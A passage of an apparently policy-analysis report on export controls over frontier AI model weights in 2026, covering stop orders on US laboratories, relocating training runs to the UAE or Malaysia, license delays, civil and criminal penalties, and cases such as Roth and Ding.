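The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework amounts to licensing. No single step created a license requirement, but a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic can't easily refuse a request to delay a release. The think tank also warns that an administration could use secret standards to favor political allies or companies in which the president's family has invested.

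Kessler's testimony supports the main part of this argument. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate if the framework was voluntary. Kessler answered that laboratories were now aware of the "tools at our disposal", which BIS could use to restrict the models of any company that bypassed the executive order's process. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree to a staggered release, and the government has not publicly punished anyone for staying out of the framework. But the framework is voluntary only in a limited sense, because the official responsible for export controls has described them as the alternative to cooperating.

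The framework covers model releases, so it is less useful against a developer that wants to move an unfinished training run abroad. A company could follow it, show each finished model to the government a month before release, and still copy checkpoints to Norway during training. Early testing and regular contact with the laboratories may still give officials some idea of what is in development, information they would need to name the right model in a letter.

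The threat of a letter is also weaker against a developer that trains abroad, because an is-informed letter under section 744.22 covers only items subject to the EAR. In November, BIS deleted the January 2025 rule's provision on foreign-made weights, so a model trained from scratch in Norway and never stored in the United States may fall outside the EAR. A developer that dislikes the framework therefore has a new reason to train offshore.

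### Bills in Congress and a possible rule

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president's decisions. It describes two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Like the Remote Access Security Act, they will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

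Anthropic also supports some form of government power. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. The company objected to the June order because the order did not follow a transparent process set out in a statute.

Later commentary has turned to the weights themselves. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right points in the chain. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system for them. The June letter contained no such protections, applied "until further notice", and set no conditions for its withdrawal.

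BIS has not issued a public rule on models to replace either the June order or the deleted list entry. Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to make more rules on the release of frontier models, but he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use category 0Y521, the temporary series it used for its 2020 control on geospatial software. The agency could describe the capabilities that worry it and apply the same requirement to every developer at once. A developer planning to train abroad could at least see such an entry in advance, whereas a letter might arrive without warning.

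## How long export controls would delay a move today

In December 2026, a US laboratory could copy a half-finished training run to its own data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without applying for a license. A Chinese laboratory moving a run to Malaysia would probably face a longer delay, mainly because of US rules on chips. The US or Chinese government could make a move much harder with a new order.

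The table compares three moves, assuming that the model is for ordinary commercial use, nobody involved is on a US blacklist, and the laboratory has not yet received an export order. "Remote operation" means that engineers in their home country run the training on chips abroad.

| | US laboratory, own cluster in the UAE | US laboratory, new parent company in the UAE | Chinese laboratory, cluster in Malaysia |
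|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | No license | No license, even to give the parent a copy | Registration if the draft catalogue describes the model; need for a license doubtful |
| Code and recipe | No license, except for advanced chip designs | No license, except for advanced chip designs | Registration if the draft describes them; need for a license doubtful |
| Staff | No license | No license | Reported travel approvals for leading researchers; exit bans possible |
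| Remote operation | No license | No license | Allowed, but uploading the model is probably an export |
| New chips | No license for eight named companies; others must apply | Exemption uncertain | US license for the laboratory's own chips, and for large clusters it rents |
| What a new order could add | A license for files, know-how and foreign staff | The same, and a ban on transfers to the parent | Refusal of a Chinese license, or a ban on the staff's travel |

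### A US laboratory's own cluster in the Gulf

Since BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, private weights and training code have ordinarily counted as EAR99, so companies can send them to the UAE without a license. The laboratory can copy the checkpoint to Abu Dhabi, upload its training code and have its engineers explain the recipe to local staff. American engineers can move there or run the training from California, because the rule on US persons' support does not cover commercial models and BIS treats computing power as a service. However, designs for advanced AI chips are on the control list, so a laboratory that develops its own chips may need a license to send the designs.

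The UAE became a more convenient destination a month after the Anthropic order. On July 10, BIS moved it into Country Group A:5, the group of close US partners, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS still requires licenses for advanced chips going there, but it exempted Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, along with their subsidiaries. Anthropic was not on the list. Companies can apply to join it, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

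The change would also make it easier to give foreign staff access to weights or code if BIS put them back on the control list, because the exemption for employees from A:5 countries now covers authorized sites in Abu Dhabi.

An order modelled on the June letter to Anthropic could require a license for the checkpoint. It could also cover the code, the recipe and foreign employees' access if Commerce named them. Such an order might not stop engineers in California from running a job on files already in Abu Dhabi, so the stop order itself would have to forbid that. BIS could also remove the laboratory from the list of companies that receive chips without a license.

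For most laboratories, finding a cluster would take longer than getting permission. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* tracks the best-known project, a data center near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI's use. The November 2026 update shows no capacity in operation. It projects capacity equivalent to 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips in December 2026 and about 2 million in January 2028. The latest satellite image behind these estimates is a year old, and a similar building in Ajman is more than a year late.

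Iran has also named the project as a military target, after which the UAE decided to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Spreading the chips across sites could make a large training run harder, because the chips in a cluster exchange data constantly.

### The same laboratory under a foreign parent

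The laboratory could instead sell itself to a company in Abu Dhabi, or its owners could set up a new holding company there. Changing owners doesn't move any files, so it isn't an export. If the parent company asks for a copy of the weights, the laboratory can send one without a license, now that BIS has repealed the January 2025 rule.

Apart from export controls, the sale would probably face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that examines foreign takeovers for national security risks. Its review and investigation can take about 90 days before a case reaches the president, who can block the deal. A holding company owned by the same American shareholders might avoid this review, but it would not bring in a new foreign owner to protect the laboratory.

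A foreign parent could also make chips harder to get. The July exemption for the UAE covers certain "U.S.-headquartered" companies. A laboratory that kept its head office in San Francisco could argue that it still qualified, but BIS could remove it from the list. If the parent were headquartered in China, the laboratory would need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world.

The July rule encourages the opposite move, because it gives companies that want to train large models in the Gulf a reason to become American-owned. BIS exempted two UAE companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep the exemption.

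Commerce could respond to the sale with a letter requiring a license for any transfer to the parent or its staff. Its argument would be stronger than for blocking a transfer to the laboratory's own site, because another company would receive the weights and might pass them on. The letter would not have to restrict the laboratory's work in California.

A new parent company would therefore do little to help a training run already in progress. The laboratory would still be an American company, with its staff and files in the United States, and the stop order would still bind it. The parent would be more useful for later models, because it could pay for a cluster abroad, hire a team and own the weights that the team trained from scratch.

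### A Chinese laboratory in Southeast Asia

A Chinese laboratory moving a training run to Malaysia has to comply with Chinese rules on technology and American rules on chips. The Chinese catalogue in force has no entry written for language models, so the laboratory has a good argument that it needs no license. But since October 16, it has had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies that the ministries proposed to add to the catalogue.

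A finished large language model probably meets one of the draft's thresholds. A checkpoint trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations might not, unless another entry covers its data or use. Registration need not take long, since DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered and began exporting within a week. If the draft becomes law, a laboratory that runs the model on its own cluster may qualify for an automatic license. If it doesn't qualify, it would need an ordinary license, and the official reviews could take up to 45 working days.

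Moving the people could be harder. Leading researchers reportedly need approval to travel, and officials can now bar people suspected of certain export violations from leaving. The laboratory could keep its engineers in China and have them run the Malaysian cluster remotely, but they would still have to upload the model and code, which the ministry would probably treat as an export.

The American controls are stricter. Mondaq notes that the license requirement for sending advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies also applies in Malaysia. The November rule extends it to chips for large clusters that these companies rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review license applications case by case, so approval is possible but hard to predict.

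The rule still lets Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s at one data center, which is too few for very large training runs but enough for efficient smaller ones. At roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that cluster would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. It could repeat the 3.3×10²⁴ operations behind DeepSeek's R1 in about four months.

Data centers that already had large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, which could help a Chinese laboratory in the short term. A laboratory that already rented 50,000 H100s in early December could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, before the deadline. BIS maintains that some of these earlier arrangements may have been unlawful, but Morrison Foerster considers that position open to dispute.

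The other gap is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. A company could rent a large cluster for recommendations and then use some of the chips to train a language model. That would break the rule, but the data center's owner might find it hard to tell the two uses apart.

Refusing an export license would stop lawful transfers of the model, but a laboratory with a team already in Malaysia could try to retrain it there. The laboratory would then need American permission for the chips. Beijing's strongest additional measure would be to forbid the overseas training run and keep the engineers in China.

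### How long a license takes

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put weights back on the control list, the delay would depend on how quickly it handled license applications. Its *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* requires it to resolve each application or refer it to the president within 90 calendar days of registering it. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, BIS has nine days for a first review, and the other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, a second one. The clock stops only in a few situations, such as while the applicant answers a question.

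In practice, many applications take longer. BIS put applications on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed its policies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). By that summer, a US official had called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years, according to a news report carried by JCtrans. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes how several experienced officials also left the agency, which has about 500 people.

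The official averages show a smaller change. The 2025 average of 62 days was barely above the 60 days that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives for 2024, so most of the slowdown since fiscal year 2023 came before the Trump administration took office. But the average covers only applications that BIS processed, so an application that has been on hold for a year does not raise it until BIS decides the case.

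Exporters report much longer waits:

| Source | What it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | About 30,500 applications processed in 2025 | Average of 62 days |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Its members' chip exports to allies, first half of 2025 | Average of 76 days |
| CSIS | 31 large technology exporters, early 2026 | 56 percent report averages over 180 days, 33 percent over 300 |

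The industry association's figure comes from Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The CSIS survey probably overstates the usual wait, because industry groups distributed it and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer. About two-thirds of the respondents were chip companies. Those that named China as a main market reported a median of 210 days. The others reported a median of 135 days, but there were only seven of them.

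Licensing used to be faster. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 56 percent of companies said that licenses comparable to their pending ones had taken one to three months before this administration. In a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Warren offers one explanation, citing reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely and that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, was stalling some to review the documents himself. Warren is a critic of the administration, and she asks BIS to confirm or explain the reports.

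There is little separate data on how long technology licenses take. BIS's annual report gives one average processing time for all items, so it does not show whether licenses for software and know-how take longer than licenses for machines. Companies in the CSIS survey complained of especially long delays for deemed exports, which suggests that a laboratory with many foreign engineers would wait longer for licenses covering those engineers than for permission to ship a machine.

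An application to send weights abroad could take much more or much less time than these figures. Licensing officers would have few precedents, and four departments might disagree about the model's risks, which could slow a decision. But Anthropic got its staff's access to Mythos 5 back in 14 days by negotiating directly with Commerce. A laboratory with good access to senior officials could probably get an answer quickly, though it would probably be a refusal if the laboratory had just received a stop order.

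A bill described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* would give BIS 90 days to decide on license applications and would order an audit of its licensing. The bill would help ordinary exporters more than a laboratory whose transfer the government opposed, because BIS could meet the deadline by refusing the license.

The government can impose new controls quickly despite the backlog. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A control can therefore take effect within days, even if companies then wait months for a license under it.

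### No control, a license requirement or a ban

The delay for a US laboratory that already has a cluster in the UAE depends on which of three legal situations it is in.

| State of the law | Moving the checkpoint | Retraining from scratch in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| No specific control, as now | Hours to days for the files | No license |
| Weights on the control list, license available | About two months on average; possibly more than six | No license, unless the code and recipe are also listed |
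| An order with a policy of denial | No lawful transfer until the government lifts the order | Lawful only if the order leaves out the code and recipe |

Once the files arrive, the laboratory still has to adapt its code to the new cluster and test it, which could take longer than the transfer.

A list entry that covers only weights can delay the laboratory by no more than the time it takes to repeat the lost training. If the full run needs 5×10²⁶ operations and the laboratory has the 253,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi, retraining from scratch would take about 57 days. If the control took effect when the run was 16 percent complete, waiting 62 days for a license and then finishing the run in another 48 would take almost two months longer than retraining. Even at 90 percent complete, waiting and finishing would take 68 days, which is still slower than retraining.

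The license matters more with a smaller cluster. On 50,000 H100s, the full run would take about 290 days. If the run was already 90 percent complete, the laboratory could finish it in about 91 days, including the average wait for a license, so it would have a strong reason to apply. A long backlog would weaken that reason, and a refusal would delay completion by nearly 200 days compared with getting the license.

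An order with a policy of denial is stricter because waiting does not help, but it would cause a long delay only if it covered the code and training recipe as well as the weights.

### Copies already abroad

A control on transfers would delay a move much less if the laboratory already has a copy of the weights abroad. Developers disclose little about where they keep their most advanced weights, but BIS noted in its January 2025 rule that they already stored smaller models' weights around the world. A data center also needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so a developer that serves users from foreign data centers has weights there.

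OpenAI agreed in 2025 to build the Abu Dhabi cluster in close coordination with the US government and plans to use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. It will need to put weights there to run its models. OpenAI probably had no weights in use there in November 2026, since Epoch AI shows no working capacity at the site that month.

Finished models are the most likely to be abroad, because developers use them to serve customers. A checkpoint from a run in progress is not serving customers, so a laboratory would normally keep it close to the cluster that is training it. An order to stop the run could therefore arrive before any copy had left the country. The laboratory could continue training an older model stored abroad, but it would have to redo the work that had gone into the new one.

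A laboratory that expected an order could store checkpoints in the UAE in advance. If it had encrypted them, it would still need permission to unlock them after the order came. With an unencrypted copy, it could continue training at once.

To prevent this, the government would have to act before the copies left. It could require developers to report where they store checkpoints, or impose the export order on the same day as the stop order. Even a one-day gap between the two orders would give a prepared laboratory time to copy everything it needed.

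### The cost of retraining and the knowledge of staff

Retraining costs money as well as time. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi cluster cost $7.6 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $4 million a day, not counting electricity and staff. Repeating 16 percent of the example run would cost about $38 million, and repeating 90 percent about $210 million. A large laboratory could afford either, but it could not use the cluster for customers or other research while retraining.

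The laboratory might recover part of the loss. Its engineers would know which settings had failed the first time and could avoid them. They might also use a better method. But a new cluster often has its own faults, and a run that depended on careful adjustments in California might not work the same way in Abu Dhabi.

Retraining would also improve the laboratory's legal position, because weights made abroad may now fall outside US export rules. A control meant to keep one checkpoint in the country could therefore leave the laboratory with a complete model that the government has less power over.

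The staff would still have to move abroad or work remotely. Manus moved about a hundred people to Singapore in a few months, but it was not training a frontier model. A laboratory would need engineers who knew how to keep a large training run going, and some would refuse to leave their homes and families for a project their own government had stopped. A small team abroad could be enough if the rest were allowed to help from California. If the stop order also covered remote work, the team abroad would have to do all the work itself.

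Engineers can also leave the company. As long as the recipe is EAR99, export law does not stop a former employee from explaining it to a foreign laboratory that is not under other restrictions. The old employer could sue to protect its trade secrets, but if it wanted the run to continue abroad, it might let its engineers share what they knew.

### What keeps a laboratory within reach

The US government has more power over an American laboratory than over the laboratory's files. The laboratory has its head office, bank accounts and most of its staff in the United States, and it may depend on government contracts. Officials can order it to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi even if all the files are already there. If the laboratory owns the foreign subsidiary that runs the cluster, it can tell the subsidiary to comply.

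Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, pointed out this dependence four days after the Anthropic order. He argued in *Emergency Pod*, an interview with Schneider (2026), that managing dangerous models requires their developers to be within US jurisdiction and on good terms with the government. He thought American companies largely met these conditions but developers elsewhere did not.

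The Manus case supports this point, since Meta had a large Chinese business to protect and did not contest Beijing's order. An American laboratory would have even more to lose at home. Its founders might move abroad, but they could not take its American customers, data centers and shareholders with them.

The United States can also put pressure on the owner of the foreign cluster. Epoch AI believes that G42 will own the chips at the Abu Dhabi site, and G42's exemption expires in April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends it or the company qualifies in another way. G42 needs American chips every year, so helping an American laboratory evade a stop order would be a serious risk. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and new chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. That threat concerns computing power for Chinese companies, but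 the United States could make a similar one over a halted training run.

This pressure works best before the chips arrive. Once a cluster is running, the United States cannot physically switch it off, and the owner can keep using it without new deliveries. A Gulf government might decide that a frontier model was worth a dispute with Washington, especially if it already had enough chips to finish the training. The United States would then have influence mainly through the laboratory's American owners and staff.

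A group of engineers that left to start a new company would be harder to stop. They would have no American headquarters or government contracts to protect, and a foreign investor could buy them computing time. But they would have to train a model from scratch unless they took a checkpoint, and taking one without the laboratory's permission would be theft. Few investors would be willing or able to pay for a cluster large enough for the engineers to compete with their former employer.

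### Whether the threat makes developers move earlier

A laboratory that fears an export order has a reason to move its work abroad before the order is issued. RSA's development of encryption in Australia shows that controls can lead companies to move work abroad. The June order made the threat more credible for AI developers, but there is little public evidence that it caused any to relocate.

In the same interview, McGuire said that Anthropic's competitors were probably wondering whether they would receive a similar letter. He was guessing, and he did not mention any company that planned to leave. Anthropic responded to the order by promising to cooperate more closely with the government.

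OpenAI's growth in Abu Dhabi began a year before the order, although the expansion might look like a move offshore. According to Lee (2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*), OpenAI signed agreements there on energy, investment and government services in November 2026. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. These deals give the company customers, money and computing power in the Gulf, and all would make sense without any threat of export controls.

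The timing of US policy makes the effect even harder to identify. The July rule gave OpenAI and seven other companies easier access to chips in the UAE weeks after the Anthropic order. If they build more there in 2027, cheaper and faster access to chips may explain it just as well as a wish to escape US control. Companies that want to evade that control would also take a risk by building where their chip supply depends on US approval.

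Customers reacted more openly. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that European politicians have called for AI systems that Washington cannot switch off. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for losing access to a model they rely on. Customers who act on this advice could give foreign developers more money and American developers a reason to set up independent businesses abroad. Such a move would take years and would be a response to lost sales more than to limits on training.

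The case for early relocation is stronger for small Chinese companies, because Beijing's treatment of Manus gives new founders a reason to start abroad. Larger laboratories such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have so far registered their exports instead.

Early relocation may also happen out of public view. Moving a head office involves lawyers, shareholders and often an announcement, but a laboratory can copy its checkpoints to the UAE in a day and tell nobody. Copying them is also the cheapest precaution against a future order. If a government threatened export controls without imposing them, American companies could therefore copy their most valuable files abroad before any order took effect, even if the companies themselves stayed in the country.

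## When moving a run abroad would be a crime

As of December 2026, a US laboratory needs no license to copy private weights to its own data center abroad, so making the copy is not an export offense. If a list entry or an is-informed letter required a license, the company could face fines for copying the weights without one, and the people who ordered or made the copy could face prison.

### Fines without fault, prison for willful violations

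Under *Penalties*, a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in the US Code, the Commerce Secretary can fine a company for an unintentional violation. The company first gets notice and a hearing, but the government does not have to prove that anyone knew about the license requirement. According to an older version of BIS's penalty guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), many violations involve only carelessness, and BIS typically settles these for a civil penalty.

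The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The dollar amount is the 2025 figure. The White House Office of Management and Budget canceled the 2026 inflation adjustment because a lapse in government funding left a gap in the price data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

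A laboratory that sends a checkpoint to its own server pays nothing for it, so the transaction's value is debatable. If the value is zero, the maximum fine is about what the first stage of the Abu Dhabi cluster costs for two and a quarter hours. BIS would more likely value the checkpoint at its training cost. The example run, stopped at 16 percent, had cost about $38 million, so the maximum fine would be twice that, or $76 million.

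BIS has recently imposed fines on that scale. Testimony from the US Department of Commerce (2026) lists $95 million against Cadence Design Systems, for exporting technology to blacklisted companies, and $252 million against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The Applied Materials fine was the statutory maximum, which implies exports worth about $126 million. BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, still told Congress that the act's fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026).

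A pending bill would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). A House committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*, 2025).

A denial order could hurt a large laboratory more than a fine. It bars a company from any transaction subject to the EAR, and bars other companies from such transactions with it. The laboratory could not lawfully buy additional advanced chips, even for a site abroad. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without hearing the company first, and can renew it.

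Criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A person convicted must also forfeit property used in the violation, the proceeds and the exported technology.

### Attempts, accomplices and later users

Someone can commit a crime even if the files never leave the country. An engineer who starts an upload that the company's firewall blocks has attempted an export. Two managers who agree to send the checkpoint may have conspired before anyone copies a file.

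ECRA also forbids people to "permit, or approve" a violation, so an executive who signs off on the transfer is as exposed to charges as the engineer who makes it. BIS has used the same part of its rules against a company president. Visual Compliance's *In the Matters of Trilogy International Associates, Inc* (2018) reports that BIS charged Trilogy with three unlicensed exports to Russia and charged its president, William Michael Johnson, with causing or aiding them. That was a civil case, but willfully helping with a violation is a crime.

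The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764* bans knowingly storing, using, servicing or financing an unlawfully exported item. An investor who knowingly pays a cloud provider to host such a checkpoint therefore breaks the law along with the provider. The ban on use matters most for a training run, because engineers who resume training from a checkpoint they know left the country unlawfully commit a new violation.

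Lying to officials is a separate offense. Suppose a laboratory lawfully copies a checkpoint to Norway, and BIS asks during a later investigation where all the copies are. The laboratory breaks the law if it hides the Norwegian one.

### John Roth's students and his laptop

The best-known prosecution over intangible exports was that of John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. He was charged under the stricter law on military items, but an AI engineer might do similar things. According to the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), Roth consulted on an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices that could steer military drones, and the contract barred foreign nationals from the project.

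Roth nevertheless brought in Xin Dai, a Chinese graduate student. The team first kept Dai away from the controlled data, but he eventually gained access to weekly reports. Roth then proposed replacing him with Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian student who had already had access to the test equipment. The university's export control officer told Roth that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the project's second phase out of the country.

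In May 2006, Roth flew to China to lecture. He took a weekly report on paper, a flash drive with other reports, and a laptop holding a related proposal to a Pentagon research agency. Nobody opened the electronic files on the trip. While in China, he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's e-mail address.

A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 on 15 counts of illegal export, one of conspiracy and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him at age 72 to four years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

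On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not yet military because the next tests would use commercial aircraft. The court answered that the controls covered every stage of a project whose goal was a military drone. A laboratory could make a similar argument about a partly trained model, but the argument would fail if the control expressly covered checkpoints or the technology for developing the finished model.

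### What the government has to prove about knowledge

Roth also argued that he could be guilty only if he knew that the data were on the government's list of military items. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and upheld his conviction in January 2011. It held that a person acts willfully if he does something he knows to be unlawful, even if he doesn't know which rule forbids it. Roth petitioned the Supreme Court on this question, as Export Law Blog described, but his conviction stood.

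The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, requires more. In a 2015 case, it held that jurors must find that the defendant knew the items were on the list, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Dobek* (2015). It still upheld the conviction because the evidence that the defendant knew was overwhelming.

Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* (2009) describes the prosecution of a man named Pulungan, who tried to export riflescopes and lied to business associates about his plans. He believed he was breaking an embargo that did not exist. The government conceded that it had to prove he knew he needed a license, and the appeals court found that lies told to get around a nonexistent embargo did not prove it.

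These cases concerned military exports. ECRA uses the same word, "willfully", so judges would probably start from the same precedents.

The floating threshold in the January 2025 rule would have made willfulness hard to prove in a borderline case, because a developer could sincerely have believed its model fell below the threshold. At Roth's trial, the judge told the jury that someone who believes in good faith that an act is lawful does not act willfully.

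A letter to a named company leaves much less room for such a belief. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic included instructions for applying for a license, according to News Times. An executive who had read it could not credibly claim ignorance under either court's standard. One delivered letter could show what a chief executive knew, without the series of warnings, contract terms and marked pages that prosecutors needed in Roth's case.

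The letter is weaker evidence of willfulness against anyone other than the company. An engineer who never heard of it does not act willfully by copying a file, so the government would want the company to tell its staff promptly. The company would want this too, because BIS treats willful blindness more severely than carelessness. A Norwegian data center owner may not know about the letter either. In the riflescope case, the judges objected strongly to an official designation that the government did not disclose until prosecutors needed it at trial. The government can avoid that objection by sending the owner a copy of the letter.

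### The same copy before and after a letter

Anthropic's models were under no export restriction until the June letter, as Just Security points out. Suppose a California laboratory receives a similar letter at noon on a Tuesday, requiring a license to send its unfinished model anywhere. The table shows how the result would depend on the date and on what the people involved knew.

| What happens | The company | The people involved |
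|---|---|---|
| A copy reaches the laboratory's Norwegian site on Monday | No violation | No violation |
| An automatic backup sends a new checkpoint on Tuesday night | Civil violation | No crime, unless someone knew and let it run |
| An engineer who has not heard of the letter sends a copy on Wednesday | Civil violation | Strong defense for the engineer; less so for a manager who hid the letter from her |
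| A director who has read the letter orders a copy on Wednesday | Civil violation and probably a crime | Probably a crime for everyone who knew |
| An engineer in Norway unlocks, on Thursday, an encrypted copy sent on Monday | Probably a civil violation | Probably a crime if the engineer knew of the letter |

Export law still allows the site to keep and train Monday's unencrypted copy. But for as long as Wednesday's copy exists, anyone who knowingly stores or trains it commits a further violation, even if the two files are identical.

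The government might try to charge Monday's transfer as evasion, since the EAR forbid any action taken "with intent to evade" them. The case would be weak because the transfer did not require a license on Monday, and the Constitution bars Congress from punishing an act that was lawful when committed.

A charge of evasion is a more serious risk after the letter arrives. If the letter covered only the model and the laboratory sent its training code to Norway to retrain the model from scratch, BIS could call this a scheme to evade the letter. The laboratory would answer that it did only what the letter did not restrict, and it would have the better argument if BIS could have listed the code and chose not to.

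### Linwei Ding and the difference ownership makes

In the main US criminal case over AI training technology, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, but did not use export law. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors alleged that three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, he began taking confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

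In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that Ding's alleged ties were to Chinese companies rather than the Chinese government.

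Each theft conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

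These charges would not work against a laboratory that moves its own training run, because trade-secret theft means taking a secret without its owner's permission. Export law applies to owners as well as thieves, so a laboratory that needs a license to send its own checkpoint abroad breaks the law by sending it without one.

An employee, even a founder, who takes a checkpoint can be prosecuted for theft even when the weights are EAR99 and need no license. If the board has decided to obey a stop order and the chief executive secretly sends the weights to a new company in Abu Dhabi, the chief executive may be stealing from the laboratory, which still owns them. If the board approves the transfer, the theft charge fails, and the government has to base its case on an export control or the stop order itself.

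### Chinese penalties

Under China's technology import and export regulations, as revised in 2020, a company that exports restricted technology without a license can receive a warning, lose its unlawful gains and be fined one to five times those gains. In serious cases, prosecutors can bring charges of smuggling, illegal business operation or leaking state secrets. Illegal business operation normally carries up to five years in prison, and more in especially serious cases. Supplying state secrets to foreigners can carry a life sentence.

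The Export Control Law, as passed in 2020, sets higher fines of five to ten times the illegal turnover, or 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000) if the turnover is below 500,000 yuan.

Penalties based on gains or turnover suit a sale better than a laboratory's transfer to its own cluster, which earns nothing at first, so the threat to individuals is more effective. That threat is also vague, because an engineer can't easily tell whether officials will treat a training recipe as a trade secret, a restricted technology or a state secret.

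Manus is the only prominent AI case. Officials reportedly barred two of its founders from leaving China, as Tech Brew describes, but there is no public report that they fined or prosecuted either man.

### Reaching people who have left

An engineer in Oslo who sends a controlled checkpoint to Dubai can violate US export law, but the United States would have trouble arresting her. Extradition usually requires a treaty and "dual criminality", meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries.

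Dual criminality could be difficult to show if the other country does not control model weights. A Norwegian court might find it enough that Norway also punishes unlicensed exports in general, or it might ask whether exporting model weights would be a crime there. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. The United States had no extradition treaty with the United Arab Emirates as of 2025, though a government can hand someone over without one.

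Prosecutors can sometimes satisfy the requirement that conduct be a crime in both countries by choosing another charge. When the United States sought the extradition of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, from Canada, it accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. She argued that Canada had no matching sanctions. A Canadian judge rejected the argument in 2020 because fraud was a crime in both countries. Canada never extradited her, however, and she went home in 2021 after a deal with US prosecutors. An employee who steals a checkpoint would be easier to extradite than an executive who moves the laboratory's own run abroad, since almost every country punishes theft.

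The time limit for bringing a US charge stops running for people who flee from justice, so they cannot wait it out abroad. A bill summarized by PolicyRisk would extend that limit from five years to ten for export violations. Someone under indictment also has to avoid third countries that might arrest them, even when just changing planes.

The government can act against property more easily than against people. It can seize assets in the United States, and a convicted company could lose any U.S. servers it used to send the files. The government cannot seize a cluster in Abu Dhabi without help from the local authorities.

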